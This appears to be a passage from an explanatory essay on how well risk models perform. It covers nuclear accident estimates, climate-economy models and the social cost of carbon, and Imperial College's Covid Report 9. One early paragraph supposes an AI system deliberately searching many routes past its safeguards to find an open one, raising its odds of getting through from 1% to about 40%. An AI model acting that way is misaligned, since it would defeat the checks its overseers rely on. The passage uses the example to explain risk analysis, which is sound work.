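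Counting accidents gives a rate of about one in 7,500 reactor-years, which is inside the study's range. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives about one in 3,750, just outside that range. The two rates differ because the Fukushima reactors failed from a common cause, a tsunami that flooded their backup power. Nobody can say exactly how far off the estimate was, because there have been so few accidents and the study examined only American plants. It was probably too low by a factor of a few, which is quite good for an estimate of an accident that commercial reactors had not yet had.

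AI researchers have borrowed these methods but will struggle to match that accuracy. A reactor has a long but countable list of parts, and engineers have failure records for most of them. Jackson and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis assumes people can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended settings.

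Reactor parts also do not try to defeat the safeguards. Of the eight common causes that Lewis and colleagues list, only acts of violence involve anyone who wants the safeguards to fail. Suppose there are 50 possible routes past a set of safeguards, and each has an independent 1% chance of being open. A random fault that follows one route would have a 1% chance of getting through. An AI system that could check all 50 and choose an open one would have about a 40% chance against the same safeguards.

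## The social cost of carbon and the dispute over climate-economy models

Economists who estimate the cost of climate change have much less data than nuclear engineers, who could count how often pumps failed, because no modern economy has been through several degrees of warming. Governments have still used the economists' estimates when deciding how strict to make rules for cars, power plants and household appliances.

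These decisions use the social cost of carbon, the total harm in today's money from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. If it is $50, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions has $50 million of climate benefits to set against its costs. A large enough error in the figure can change whether a rule appears to be worth its costs.

### From one tonne to a price

The estimates come from integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this line of work. It has four main steps:

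1. Economic activity produces emissions, minus whatever people pay to avoid.
2. The emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet.
3. A damage function, an equation linking warming to economic loss, gives the output lost in each period.
4. A discount rate converts future losses into today's money.

To get a price, a modeller runs the model twice, adding a little extra carbon dioxide in the second run. Later years become slightly warmer and output slightly smaller. If one extra tonne reduces output by *h*ₜ dollars in year *t*, and the discount rate is *r*, the social cost of carbon is the sum over all future years of

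*h*ₜ / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

The calculation can be done roughly by hand. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne adds about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. If the damage function is 0.25% of output multiplied by the square of the warming, the loss at 2°C is 1% of output and is rising at a rate of 1% of output per extra degree. In a $100 trillion world economy, that rate is $1 trillion a year per degree, so the extra tonne costs about 45 cents a year.

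The yearly loss is small, but it continues for centuries because the warming does. The social cost of carbon therefore depends on how those losses are added up.

### What discounting does

Economists discount future losses partly because money invested today grows, and partly because an extra dollar should matter less to people who are richer. The table shows the effect of discounting on $100 of harm a century from now and on the tonne in the example.

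| Discount rate | $100 of harm in 100 years | The tonne, if harm stays at 45 cents a year | The tonne, if harm grows 1.5% a year with the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.76 | $9 | $13 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $15 | $30 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $22.50 | $90 |

The climate is the same in every row, but in the last column, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% makes the social cost of carbon seven times as high.

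Many economists build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*.

Here *g* is the growth of consumption per person, *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer, and *ρ* is a further discount on wellbeing simply because it comes later. The British economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the UK government in 2006, used about 1.3% for *g*, 1 for *η* and 0.1% for *ρ*, which give a rate of 1.4%. He set *ρ* above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. Nordhaus chose values that matched returns in financial markets, roughly 2%, 2 and 1.5%, which give 5.5%. Harm of $100 a century from now is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

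Forecasts of economic growth can eventually be checked against what happens, but no observations could validate an answer to the moral question of whether a child born in 2100 counts for less than one born today. A minister who adopts an expert's estimate of the social cost of carbon also adopts the expert's answer to that question, perhaps without noticing.

### Pindyck's charge

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the harshest well-known critic of these models. He first called them "close to useless" for policy analysis, then wrote in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that this description was generous. He argues that the models create an illusion of knowledge and precision, which can mislead policymakers into thinking the forecasts have a scientific basis.

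Pindyck begins with the modeller's freedom to choose inputs. Nordhaus got a social cost of $11 a tonne from a version of DICE, while Stern's results from the PAGE model were consistent with more than $200. Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the discount rate and very little to the choice of model. He argues that someone who has settled on a rate hardly needs the model, and that someone who wants a strict or lax climate policy can pick a rate that supports it.

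He is even more scathing about damage functions. In DICE, the share of output that remains after warming of *T* degrees is

1 / (1 + *π*₁*T* + *π*₂*T*²).

Pindyck says this equation was made up, with no theory or data to support its shape. That is a little unfair, since modellers choose *π*₁ and *π*₂ to match the common view that warming of 1°C to 4°C would cost a few percent of output, and some research supports that view. His criticism is much stronger at higher temperatures. He suggests replacing the square with a cube and asks what would distinguish the two equations. In the table below, *π*₁ is zero and both equations give the same loss at 3°C.

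| Warming | Output lost, with a square | Output lost, with a cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2°C | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 3°C | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 4°C | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 6°C | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| 10°C | 20.0% | 45.5% |

Up to 4°C, the curves are too close to choose between on present evidence. At 10°C, one gives more than twice the loss of the other. This is the same problem as O'Hagan's straight line, except that O'Hagan's analyst at least had 91 measurements. Economists do have many studies of how weather affects output, but Pindyck objects that these cover short periods and small temperature changes. They cannot show what happens to an economy in the 50 years after it warms by 5°C.

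He considers this fatal because he thinks the main reason for a strict climate policy is the chance of a catastrophe, where the models are least useful. Unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely course of warming does too little damage, too far in the future, to produce a high social cost of carbon.

His complaint about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is weaker now than when he made it. He argued that sensitivity was largely unknown and would probably stay that way for the foreseeable future, but the IPCC used several independent lines of evidence to narrow its likely range from 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5°C to 4°C in 2021. Research on damages has not made comparable progress. A 2026 page from the Grantham Research Institute in London, *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*, still describes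 existing estimates as fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain.

### Why he rejects probability distributions

Modellers can express their uncertainty about *π*₂ by using a probability distribution instead of a single value and running a Monte Carlo simulation, as SaferAI did for cyber attacks.

Pindyck thinks this gains nothing, because nobody knows which distribution to use. In earlier work he adjusted three plausible distributions for future warming to have the same mean and variance, and they still implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. The simulation also doesn't change the form of the equation. If a modeller puts a distribution on *π*₂ in the squared version above, the results at 6°C will cluster around a loss of 8%, however many draws the computer makes. Doing the same with the cubed version will give results around 15%, and the margin of error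 for each version may exclude the other's result.

A simulation can show which of the stated uncertainties matters most, and it stops people from treating an average as a certainty. The claim that we learn nothing from simulations is therefore too strong.

Pindyck also worries that readers trust an argument more when it comes from a computer model. He compares climate-economy models with those in the 1970s dispute over *The Limits to Growth*, whose simulations seemed to show that the world would soon run out of resources. The simulations ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes, but he thinks people trusted the argument because a computer had produced the results. He accepts that climate economists try much harder to base their equations on science.

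### What he would use instead

His alternative is to ask experts about catastrophes. In his illustration, if nobody cuts emissions, there might be a 20% chance of a 10% fall in world output in 50 years, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall. The expected loss is 2% + 3% + 2.5%, or 7.5% of output. The experts also estimate the total cut in emissions that would prevent these outcomes. Dividing the present value of the avoided losses by the tonnes cut gives a rough social cost of carbon.

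To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose the world economy is then worth $200 trillion a year, the expected loss of $15 trillion recurs every year afterwards, and preventing it means cutting emissions by a trillion tonnes. The social cost comes to about $279 a tonne at a discount rate of 2%, $114 at 3% and $26 at 5%. Pindyck admits that his method still depends on the discount rate. Experts also have no better data on the chance of a 50% fall in output than Nordhaus had on the shape of his curve. But the calculation is short enough for a reader to see where every number came from.

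He later tried this in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), surveying economists and climate scientists. Their answers averaged $200 a tonne or more, with large differences between respondents. After he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. Both results were well above the official US estimate of the time, so his criticism is not a reason to do less about climate change.

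### Weitzman's fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that under some conditions the expected harm from climate change is infinite, so costs and benefits can't be compared in the ordinary way.

The argument depends on how fast probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. Suppose disasters come in steps, each three times as harmful as the one before, and the first causes one unit of harm. If the first step has a probability of one in four and each later step is a quarter as likely as the last, each adds three quarters as much expected harm as the one before, and the total approaches 1 unit. If the first step instead has a probability of one in two and each later step is half as likely as the last, each adds 1.5 times as much as the one before. Ten steps then add up to about 57 units and twenty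 to about 3,300, and the total keeps growing as more steps are added. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly.

Weitzman expected a fat tail because people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. They may have underestimated that spread, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely than a standard bell curve would suggest. More data reduces the problem, but no finite amount removes it. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing.

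He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on climate policy. Capping how bad the worst outcome could be, which roughly means setting a value on civilisation, makes the total finite. But the result then depends heavily on where the cap is set, just as the total in the example depends on whether the sum stops after ten steps or twenty.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and people's dislike of extreme loss must rise without limit, and he saw no convincing evidence that both were true of climate change. Taken literally, the same reasoning implies that society should spend almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of a fatal asteroid strike, which nobody does. He also tried extreme values in DICE and found that a catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage was very severe and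 governments failed to respond. If they learned in time that warming was running high, they could cut emissions faster.

The asteroid objection is a good one against the infinity, but it does not show that the tail is unimportant. Weitzman had anticipated it. He listed other risks that might call for the same treatment, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems", but thought climate change stood out because a disastrous outcome was not all that unlikely. Nordhaus's test with DICE is less persuasive because it uses the model's damage function, whose behaviour at high temperatures is in dispute. Correcting course in time is possible only if warnings arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

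### The case for having a model

Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defend the models in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, as does John Weyant in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*. None of the three claims the models are accurate. Metcalf and Stock argue that regulators need a figure for the social cost of carbon and that the sensible response to its flaws is more research and regular, open revision. Weyant emphasises the general lessons people have learned from the models, such as how much money is saved by cutting emissions where and when it costs least.

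A regulator cannot avoid putting some value on emissions. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion, prevent 20 million tonnes of emissions and have no other benefits. Adopting it makes sense only if preventing a tonne is worth at least $50, so either adopting or rejecting the rule implies a judgment about that value. An agency that refuses to choose a figure usually ends up using zero, because its analysis counts the rule's costs but not the benefit of lower emissions. In 2008 a US appeals court rejected fuel economy standards on these grounds. The transport regulator had argued that the value of cutting emissions was too uncertain to include, but the court held that, whatever the value was, it was "certainly not zero".

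This shows that a decision needs a number, but not that the number should come from DICE. Pindyck accepts that policymakers need an estimate and proposes a way to get one. The defenders' better argument is that experts who give a figure have some model in mind anyway, and others can criticise and improve it only if it is written down. Pindyck replies that large models are written in a form few outsiders can follow.

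In *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the US National Academies recommended splitting the calculation of the social cost of carbon into four modules, for population and the economy, the climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists in each field could check their own module and replace it without rebuilding the rest, and the government would update the whole estimate about every five years. Modules make errors easier to find, but the estimate can still omit an effect such as ice sheet collapse if the climate specialists and the damage specialists each assume the other group will include it.

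### The official US figures

An interagency working group set the first government-wide US figure for the social cost of carbon in 2010 by averaging the results of DICE, PAGE and a third model called FUND. It chose a central discount rate of 3%, which Pindyck describes as a number all the members could live with. The dollar amounts below are in the prices of different years, so small differences between them mean little.

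| Published | Central figure per tonne | Discount rate | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | The whole world's |
| 2013 | $33 | 3% | The whole world's |
| 2017–2020 | about $1 to $7 | 7% and 3% | Those in the United States |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | The whole world's |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | The whole world's |
| 2025 | None | – | – |

The 2013 increase, from $21 to $33 for a tonne emitted in 2010, came from new versions of the same three models at the same discount rates, so the models matter more than Pindyck allows. During the first Trump administration the estimate fell to a few dollars, mainly because officials chose to stop counting harm abroad and to give less weight to future harm by adding a 7% discount rate.

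The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 revision followed most of the National Academies' advice. It replaced the three old models with separate modules, used three different damage functions and lowered the central discount rate to 2%. At that rate, the three damage functions produced estimates between $190 and $200 per ton of carbon dioxide. But the estimate was $120 at a discount rate of 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

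A 2022 paper by Kevin Rennert and colleagues, whose model supplied one of the three damage functions, lets readers roughly separate the causes of the increase. Their model gives $80 a tonne at a 3% discount rate and $185 at 2%. Newer research and projections therefore raised the estimate by a little over half from the previous official figure of $51, and the lower discount rate then more than doubled it. The agreement between the three damage functions is welcome, but they all omit many kinds of harm that economists cannot yet price.

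In 2025 the second Trump administration abandoned the estimate. An executive order disbanded the working group, and in May Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). It instructs agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it. Even if a court makes them count emissions, they should not convert the harm into dollars, because Clark considers the uncertainties "too great" and thinks the result would mislead the public. He expects agencies to need a dollar figure in few cases or none.

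Like Pindyck, Clark cites uncertainty about the discount rate, future economic growth and the link between warming and economic loss. He also questions whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, although the scientific evidence that they are is overwhelming. Pindyck's response to uncertainty was to want a simpler estimate that gave catastrophe its due weight, whereas agencies following Clark's memo compare the costs of a rule with a climate benefit that has no dollar value. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the official estimate, told Lisa Friedman of The New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

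The dispute over models became less relevant in February 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for regulating them. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the agency presented the repeal as a matter of legal interpretation, not scientific analysis; a better damage function would not have answered that argument. The agency also partly repealed its carbon standards for power plants, in a rule that GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* reviewed in October.

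As of December 2026, the federal government has no official social cost of carbon, but researchers outside government still estimate what its decisions cost. The Environmental Protection Agency expects the repeal of vehicle standards to save Americans money. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from Resources for the Future, a Washington institute for environmental economics, estimates a net cost of more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

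### A damage function from data

Pindyck complained in 2015 that damage functions had no data behind them. Since then, economists have fitted many such functions to records of weather and growth. The most influential recent attempt was *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), in which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) used about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions.

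The method compares a region's growth in unusually hot, wet or variable years with its growth in ordinary ones, then applies that relationship between weather and growth to projected weather. Kotz and colleagues estimated that by mid-century average incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. The loss came to $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

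Estimates of climate damage depend heavily on how long a change in the weather continues to affect growth. Suppose an economy that normally grows 2% a year becomes permanently warmer, and the warming cuts growth to 1%. If growth recovers after a year, output stays about 1% below its old path. If the slower growth lasts ten years, the gap reaches about 9%, and if growth never recovers, the gap is 22% after 25 years. Kotz and colleagues allowed effects to persist for up to ten years.

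The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, adopted their damage function in November 2024. Its members use its scenarios to examine how climate change and climate policy could affect banks. In the previous edition, world output in 2050 was 2% to 5% lower than it would be without climate change or climate policy, depending on the scenario. In the new edition, the loss was 7% to 15% (NGFS 2024).

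That overview attributes most of the increase to the persistence of climate shocks. A year later, Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, called persistence an unresolved question. The same note says that functions of this type leave out sea-level rise, extremes that have not happened yet and future adaptation. In earlier editions, the network had used pessimistic assumptions because its old damage function probably understated losses. With the new function, it removed that safety margin by switching to middle estimates.

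### Uzbekistan

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the paper, which had appeared in the same journal. In *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) repeated the analysis with one country removed from the data at a time. Removing Uzbekistan changed the projections dramatically, while removing any other country barely changed them, according to the Daily Herald. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050, and from 62% to 23% in 2100 under high emissions, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The lower figures were close to those in earlier research.

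The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000, and parts of it growing by more than 90% in 2010. But in World Bank figures cited by Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, the country's annual growth over 40 years ranged from -0.2% to 7.7%.

One small country could do this because, in a standard regression, each observation's influence on the slope grows in proportion to its distance from the average. A false fall of 90% therefore shifts the slope about 18 times as much as a real fall of 5% in the same weather. The other 1,600 or so regions could not offset the error, because their ordinary fluctuations largely cancelled out. Peer reviewers and the central banks missed the error, although the check that exposed it needed no new data.

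The second critique would have applied even with perfect data. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that Kotz and colleagues had underestimated their uncertainty because nearby regions tend to have similar weather and economic shocks. Treating these regions as independent counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. As an extreme illustration, if every pair among 1,600 regions had a correlation of just 0.05, their average would carry about as much information as that of 20 independent regions. After correcting for these correlations, Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant. The data therefore could not rule out a much smaller effect or none, but this does not show that warming does no harm.

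Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for anomalies and allowed for links between regions. According to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), the central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, and estimated yearly damage from $38 trillion to $32 trillion. The summary of *Recalibrating climate risk* notes that the range widened to 6–31%.

The small revision from 19% to 17% makes the central estimate look far more stable than it is. Bearpark and colleagues dropped Uzbekistan, otherwise kept the original method and got 6%. Kotz and colleagues repaired the data, but also changed the method, and got 17%. Both analyses deal with the faulty data, so most of the gap between them must come from decisions about the form of the model.

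### The retraction and the central banks

*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In a statement to the website Retraction Watch, passed on by PIK (2025), they broadly agreed with the criticisms but maintained that the economic damage from climate change is substantial and outweighs the cost of ambitious action. They planned to submit a new version for peer review.

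The NGFS had told users after the August critiques that the revision had "limited impacts on results". When the paper was retracted, NGFS (2025) left the scenarios in place and asked users to keep the retraction in mind when interpreting them. It pointed out that the scenarios are not forecasts and that the parts about only the costs of climate policy did not use the paper. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026.

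Calling the scenarios conditional projections does not solve the problem, because a bank that asks what would happen at a given level of warming still relies on the damage function, which was the part that failed. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists regulators that used the scenarios in stress tests, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. These regulators had used earlier editions, so they avoided the failed damage function by luck.

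How much the error matters depends on how the estimate is used. Under both the old and the new damage function, continuing with current policies cost more by 2050 than an orderly move to net zero emissions, so a government that only wanted to rank those two paths would have reached the same answer. The claim that damages exceed the cost of action might also still hold. If the $38 trillion shrank in proportion to the fall from 19% to 6%, it would still be almost twice the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, though Schötz's criticism would apply to that figure too. The error matters much more to a supervisor deciding how much capital a bank must hold against climate losses, because that decision depends on the size of the loss.

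By early December 2026, neither the new NGFS scenarios nor a peer-reviewed version of the paper seems to have appeared. Alternatives have begun to appear. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Reprojecting SSP-RCP based macroeconomic damages under NGFS scenario x IAM* describes how to fit a separate set of 2026 damage estimates for 191 economies to the network's existing scenarios. In November, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner reported in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that most projections leave out differences in warming between seasons, and that including them raises the estimated damage to growth by about 16%. Their estimates also come from past swings in the weather, so they cannot show how several degrees of lasting warming would affect an economy.

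## Imperial College's Report 9 and the testing of epidemic models

The central banks had about a year to reconsider their climate scenarios, but in March 2020 the British government had days to decide how to respond to Covid-19, a disease unknown to doctors three months earlier. Some of the government's evidence came from a simulation that researchers at Imperial College London published on 16 March as *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), usually known as Report 9.

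Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody tried to slow the epidemic. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited the report's model as one of the main reasons for the UK lockdown that began a week later.

Some critics of Report 9 called its code unreliable. Others objected that the results depended too heavily on uncertain inputs, or that the model left out something important about how diseases spread. People often treated these complaints as one, but a model can pass a test for one of these problems and fail a test for another.

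### What the simulation contained

Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, later described its model, CovidSim, to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). The model tracks each simulated person separately. It divides a map of the country into squares one kilometre across and fills them with people whose ages and household sizes match the census. Each person belongs to a household, and many also belong to a school, university or workplace. Infected people can pass on the virus in any of these places or in the wider community, and random draws determine whom they infect.

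The model's total number of deaths depends most on two inputs. The first is the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Report 9 used a central value of 2.4 and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. The second is the infection fatality rate, the share of people who die out of everyone infected, including those with mild or no symptoms. Report 9 put it at 0.9% for Britain.

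The researchers then simulated mitigation and suppression policies. Mitigation slows an epidemic but lets it continue until enough people are immune. Suppression shrinks the epidemic by cutting infections until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A table in Report 9 compares the effects of several temporary mitigation measures with doing nothing. The figures below are for an *R*₀ of 2.4 and the earliest start date.

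| Measures | Cut in peak demand for beds | Cut in total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Close schools and universities | 14% | 2% |
| Isolate people with symptoms | 33% | 17% |
| Isolate them and quarantine their households | 53% | 31% |
| Do both, and have over-70s reduce contacts | 67% | 49% |
| Do all of these, and close schools and universities | 69% | 29% |

In the last row, adding a measure leads to more deaths, probably because the measures were temporary. Stricter measures leave more people without immunity, so a bigger second wave follows when they end.

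In the simulation, even the best mitigation package resulted in about 250,000 deaths and far more patients than hospitals could treat. The researchers concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) explains that "viable" meant able to meet the government's goal of not overwhelming the health service. The simulation could estimate how many beds a policy would require, but it could not show that running out of beds was worse than months of closed schools and businesses.

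### A condition that never held

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths if the country took no measures and people carried on as normal. Britain closed schools, locked down several times and vaccinated most adults. By 2023 the United Kingdom had recorded roughly 226,000 deaths with Covid. That is less than half the projection, but it doesn't show whether the projection was right or wrong, because the conditions it assumed never occurred.

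The parts of such a projection can still be tested. Ferguson compares several of the team's assumptions with later evidence from the first British wave.

| Assumption in Report 9 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% of infected people die | 0.9% to 1.6% |
| Each infected person infects 2.0 to 2.6 others at first | About 2.8 to 3 |
| 4.4% of infected people need hospital treatment | About 3% |
| Children catch the virus as easily as adults | Children under 14 caught it less easily |

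Ferguson has an interest in how this comparison turns out, but several of the fatality estimates come from other research groups. The fatality rate was the most important input to the projection of 510,000 deaths, and it held up well. This supports only one part of the calculation, however, because the projection also depends on how many people would have caught the virus.

Bulgaria offers a rough comparison. It locked down early in spring 2020, lifted most of its measures by autumn and brought few back afterwards. About 0.25% of the population died in the wave of November and December, measured by deaths above the normal number, and another 0.2% died between March and May 2021. The same combined share of Great Britain's population would be about 290,000 people. The comparison is imperfect because Bulgaria had some measures in place, people probably took their own precautions, and its hospitals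 and population differ from Britain's. But it makes hundreds of thousands of British deaths look like a realistic possibility.

The suppression scenarios came closer to what Britain did. They projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths, according to *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*, and the United Kingdom already had about 40,800 by July 2020. But comparing these figures is still not a fair test of the model. In the slowest scenario, strict measures began when intensive care units had admitted 400 Covid patients in a week, and Britain had already passed that point by 22 March, the day before lockdown. Ferguson also points out that the lockdown was stricter than anything his team had simulated.

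### Running the code again

The Imperial team did not publish its code with the report, which made people suspicious. With help from Microsoft and GitHub, the team rewrote the program and released it in April 2020. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher and co-founder of the CODECHECK service, then ran it independently. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May.

Eglen's output files were identical to Ferguson's for the same version of the program. Most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9, and the main findings were the same. Other researchers later obtained the original, unreleased code and reproduced the published results exactly on Microsoft's cloud service, but their attempt on a Linux machine failed.

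Eglen's reproduction of the results settles the narrow complaint that nobody could reproduce them. Reproduction is a weaker test than verification, because a program with an error will usually repeat it on every run. It is weaker still than validation, and Eglen did not review the epidemiology.

Comparing separately built models is a better way to find coding mistakes. Ferguson reports that his team later got almost identical British results from a much simpler model, which tracks the number of people in each stage of infection instead of simulating each person. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020), from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, projected a median of 350,000 British deaths without intervention. This is about a third lower than Report 9's figure, but it would have posed much the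 same problem for the government.

### Changing the inputs

CovidSim has 940 inputs, although many have no effect in a Covid simulation. Researchers outside Imperial tested how much its results depended on these inputs. With advice from Ferguson's team, they picked 60 uncertain inputs for initial tests and kept the 19 that seemed to matter most. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range, treated every value as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

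In the first scenario, *R*₀ was 2.4. Distancing and school closures began when more than 60 Covid patients entered intensive care in a week and stopped when the number fell below 15. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. When the researchers varied the inputs, the average projection was nearly twice as high, and a few combinations produced projections five or six times as high.

The researchers also compared the spread of the inputs with the spread of the results. They divided each standard deviation by the corresponding mean so that they could compare quantities in different units, such as delays and deaths. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for the projected deaths, so the model roughly tripled the uncertainty. In the second scenario, which had a higher *R*₀ and looser triggers, the model doubled it.

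Epidemics magnify small differences because infections grow exponentially. The values of *R*₀ in Report 9 implied that infections would double every 3.8 to 5 days without any measures. After 30 days, one infection becomes 64 with a doubling time of 5 days, but about 240 with a doubling time of 3.8 days. A government can partly correct for this by waiting for a fixed number of patients before acting, but it can't prevent the infections that occur before its measures take effect.

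Report 9's well-known do-nothing projection of 510,000 deaths was much less sensitive to its inputs than the lesser-known figure of 8,700. Raising *R*₀ by 30%, from 2.0 to 2.6, raised projected do-nothing deaths by 34%, from 410,000 to 550,000. Faster growth brings the peak forward, but an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect. The total is also proportional to the fatality rate, so halving that rate halves the deaths.

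Varying the inputs did not make the suppression scenarios match the recorded deaths. Both simulated epidemics started too slowly, presumably because the virus had spread further by mid-March than the team knew. Each scenario fixed the starting point and the policy, so the range of results did not reflect uncertainty about either. The researchers who ran the test acknowledged that Report 9 had never claimed to predict the number of deaths in the following months.

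### People who are not alike

The most serious objection, made by Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, is that the models behind British policy left out most of the differences between individuals. People who meet many others or catch infections easily tend to catch a new virus first. Once they are immune, the virus spreads less easily, because the people who remain susceptible tend to meet fewer others or be harder to infect.

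In a simple model with identical people, the rate at which each infected person infects others is proportional to *S*, the share of the population still susceptible. Wood and colleagues show that, under a common assumption about how people vary, the rate is instead proportional to

*S*^*λ*,

where *λ* is 1 if everyone is identical and rises as people become more varied. If *v* is the variance divided by the square of the mean, *λ* is 1 + *v* when people differ only in how easily they catch the virus. It is 1 + 2*v* when they differ in how many contacts they have, because sociable people are both more likely to catch the virus and more likely to pass it on.

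Suppose *R*₀ is 2.4 and 30% of people have had the virus, so *S* is 0.7. If people are identical, each infected person infects 2.4 × 0.7, or about 1.7 others, and the epidemic keeps growing. If *λ* is 2.9, each infects 2.4 × 0.7^2.9, or about 0.85 others, and the epidemic is shrinking.

The share of people who eventually catch the virus, *x*, is the solution of

*x* = 1 − (1 + (*λ* − 1)*R*₀*x*)^(−1/(*λ* − 1)).

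The table applies this equation to a population of 65 million, roughly that of Great Britain, with an *R*₀ of 2.4 and a fatality rate of 0.9%. It uses estimates of *λ* that Wood and colleagues cite.

| How much people vary | *λ* | Eventually infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 88% | 510,000 |
| By age only, as in models advising the government | 1.2 | 80% | 470,000 |
| As estimated for England and Scotland | 2.9 | 44% | 260,000 |
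| As estimated for several US cities | 4.1 to 4.7 | 29% to 33% | 170,000 to 190,000 |

Leaving out these differences could therefore double the projected deaths or more. Ferguson writes that all the models used by the government's modelling group would have projected that at least 80% of people would be infected at an *R*₀ of 2.5 or more. Their agreement is much less reassuring if they all treated people as too similar.

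Ferguson gave his evidence before this paper appeared, but some of it is relevant. CovidSim includes differences in how infectious people are and places them in households, schools and workplaces, so its simulated people are not identical. The differences in infectiousness do not help much here. If some infected people spread the virus widely but are no more likely than anyone else to catch it, they do not become immune any sooner, and the epidemic ends up about the same size.

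The estimates of *λ* are uncertain too. Infections slow down when the most exposed people become immune and also when everyone becomes more careful, and in 2020 both happened at once. If a model is fitted to the slowdown, its estimate of the effect of immunity could easily include the effect of caution. The equation also assumes that the people with the most contacts in March still have the most contacts in September. If students and office workers swap levels of contact, some of the protection disappears. The figure of 510,000 was probably too high for this reason, but the size of the error is hard to establish.

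Another omission worked in the opposite direction. Report 9's fatality rate assumed that patients could get hospital treatment, but most could not have in an epidemic of that size. Ferguson therefore thinks the projection was probably too low. In March 2020 his colleague Steven Riley made a different model, in which the fatality rate rose four- or fivefold when hospitals were full and frightened people changed their behaviour. It projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson accepted that fatality would rise but found the extra assumptions hard to defend in detail, and he thinks the increase in Riley's model was larger than the one that later occurred.

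These doubts matter more for some uses than for others. Ferguson argues that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even if the fatality rate had been 0.3%, a third of the team's estimate. If he is right, even a projection double the true figure would have correctly ranked suppression above mitigation for a government determined to protect its hospitals.

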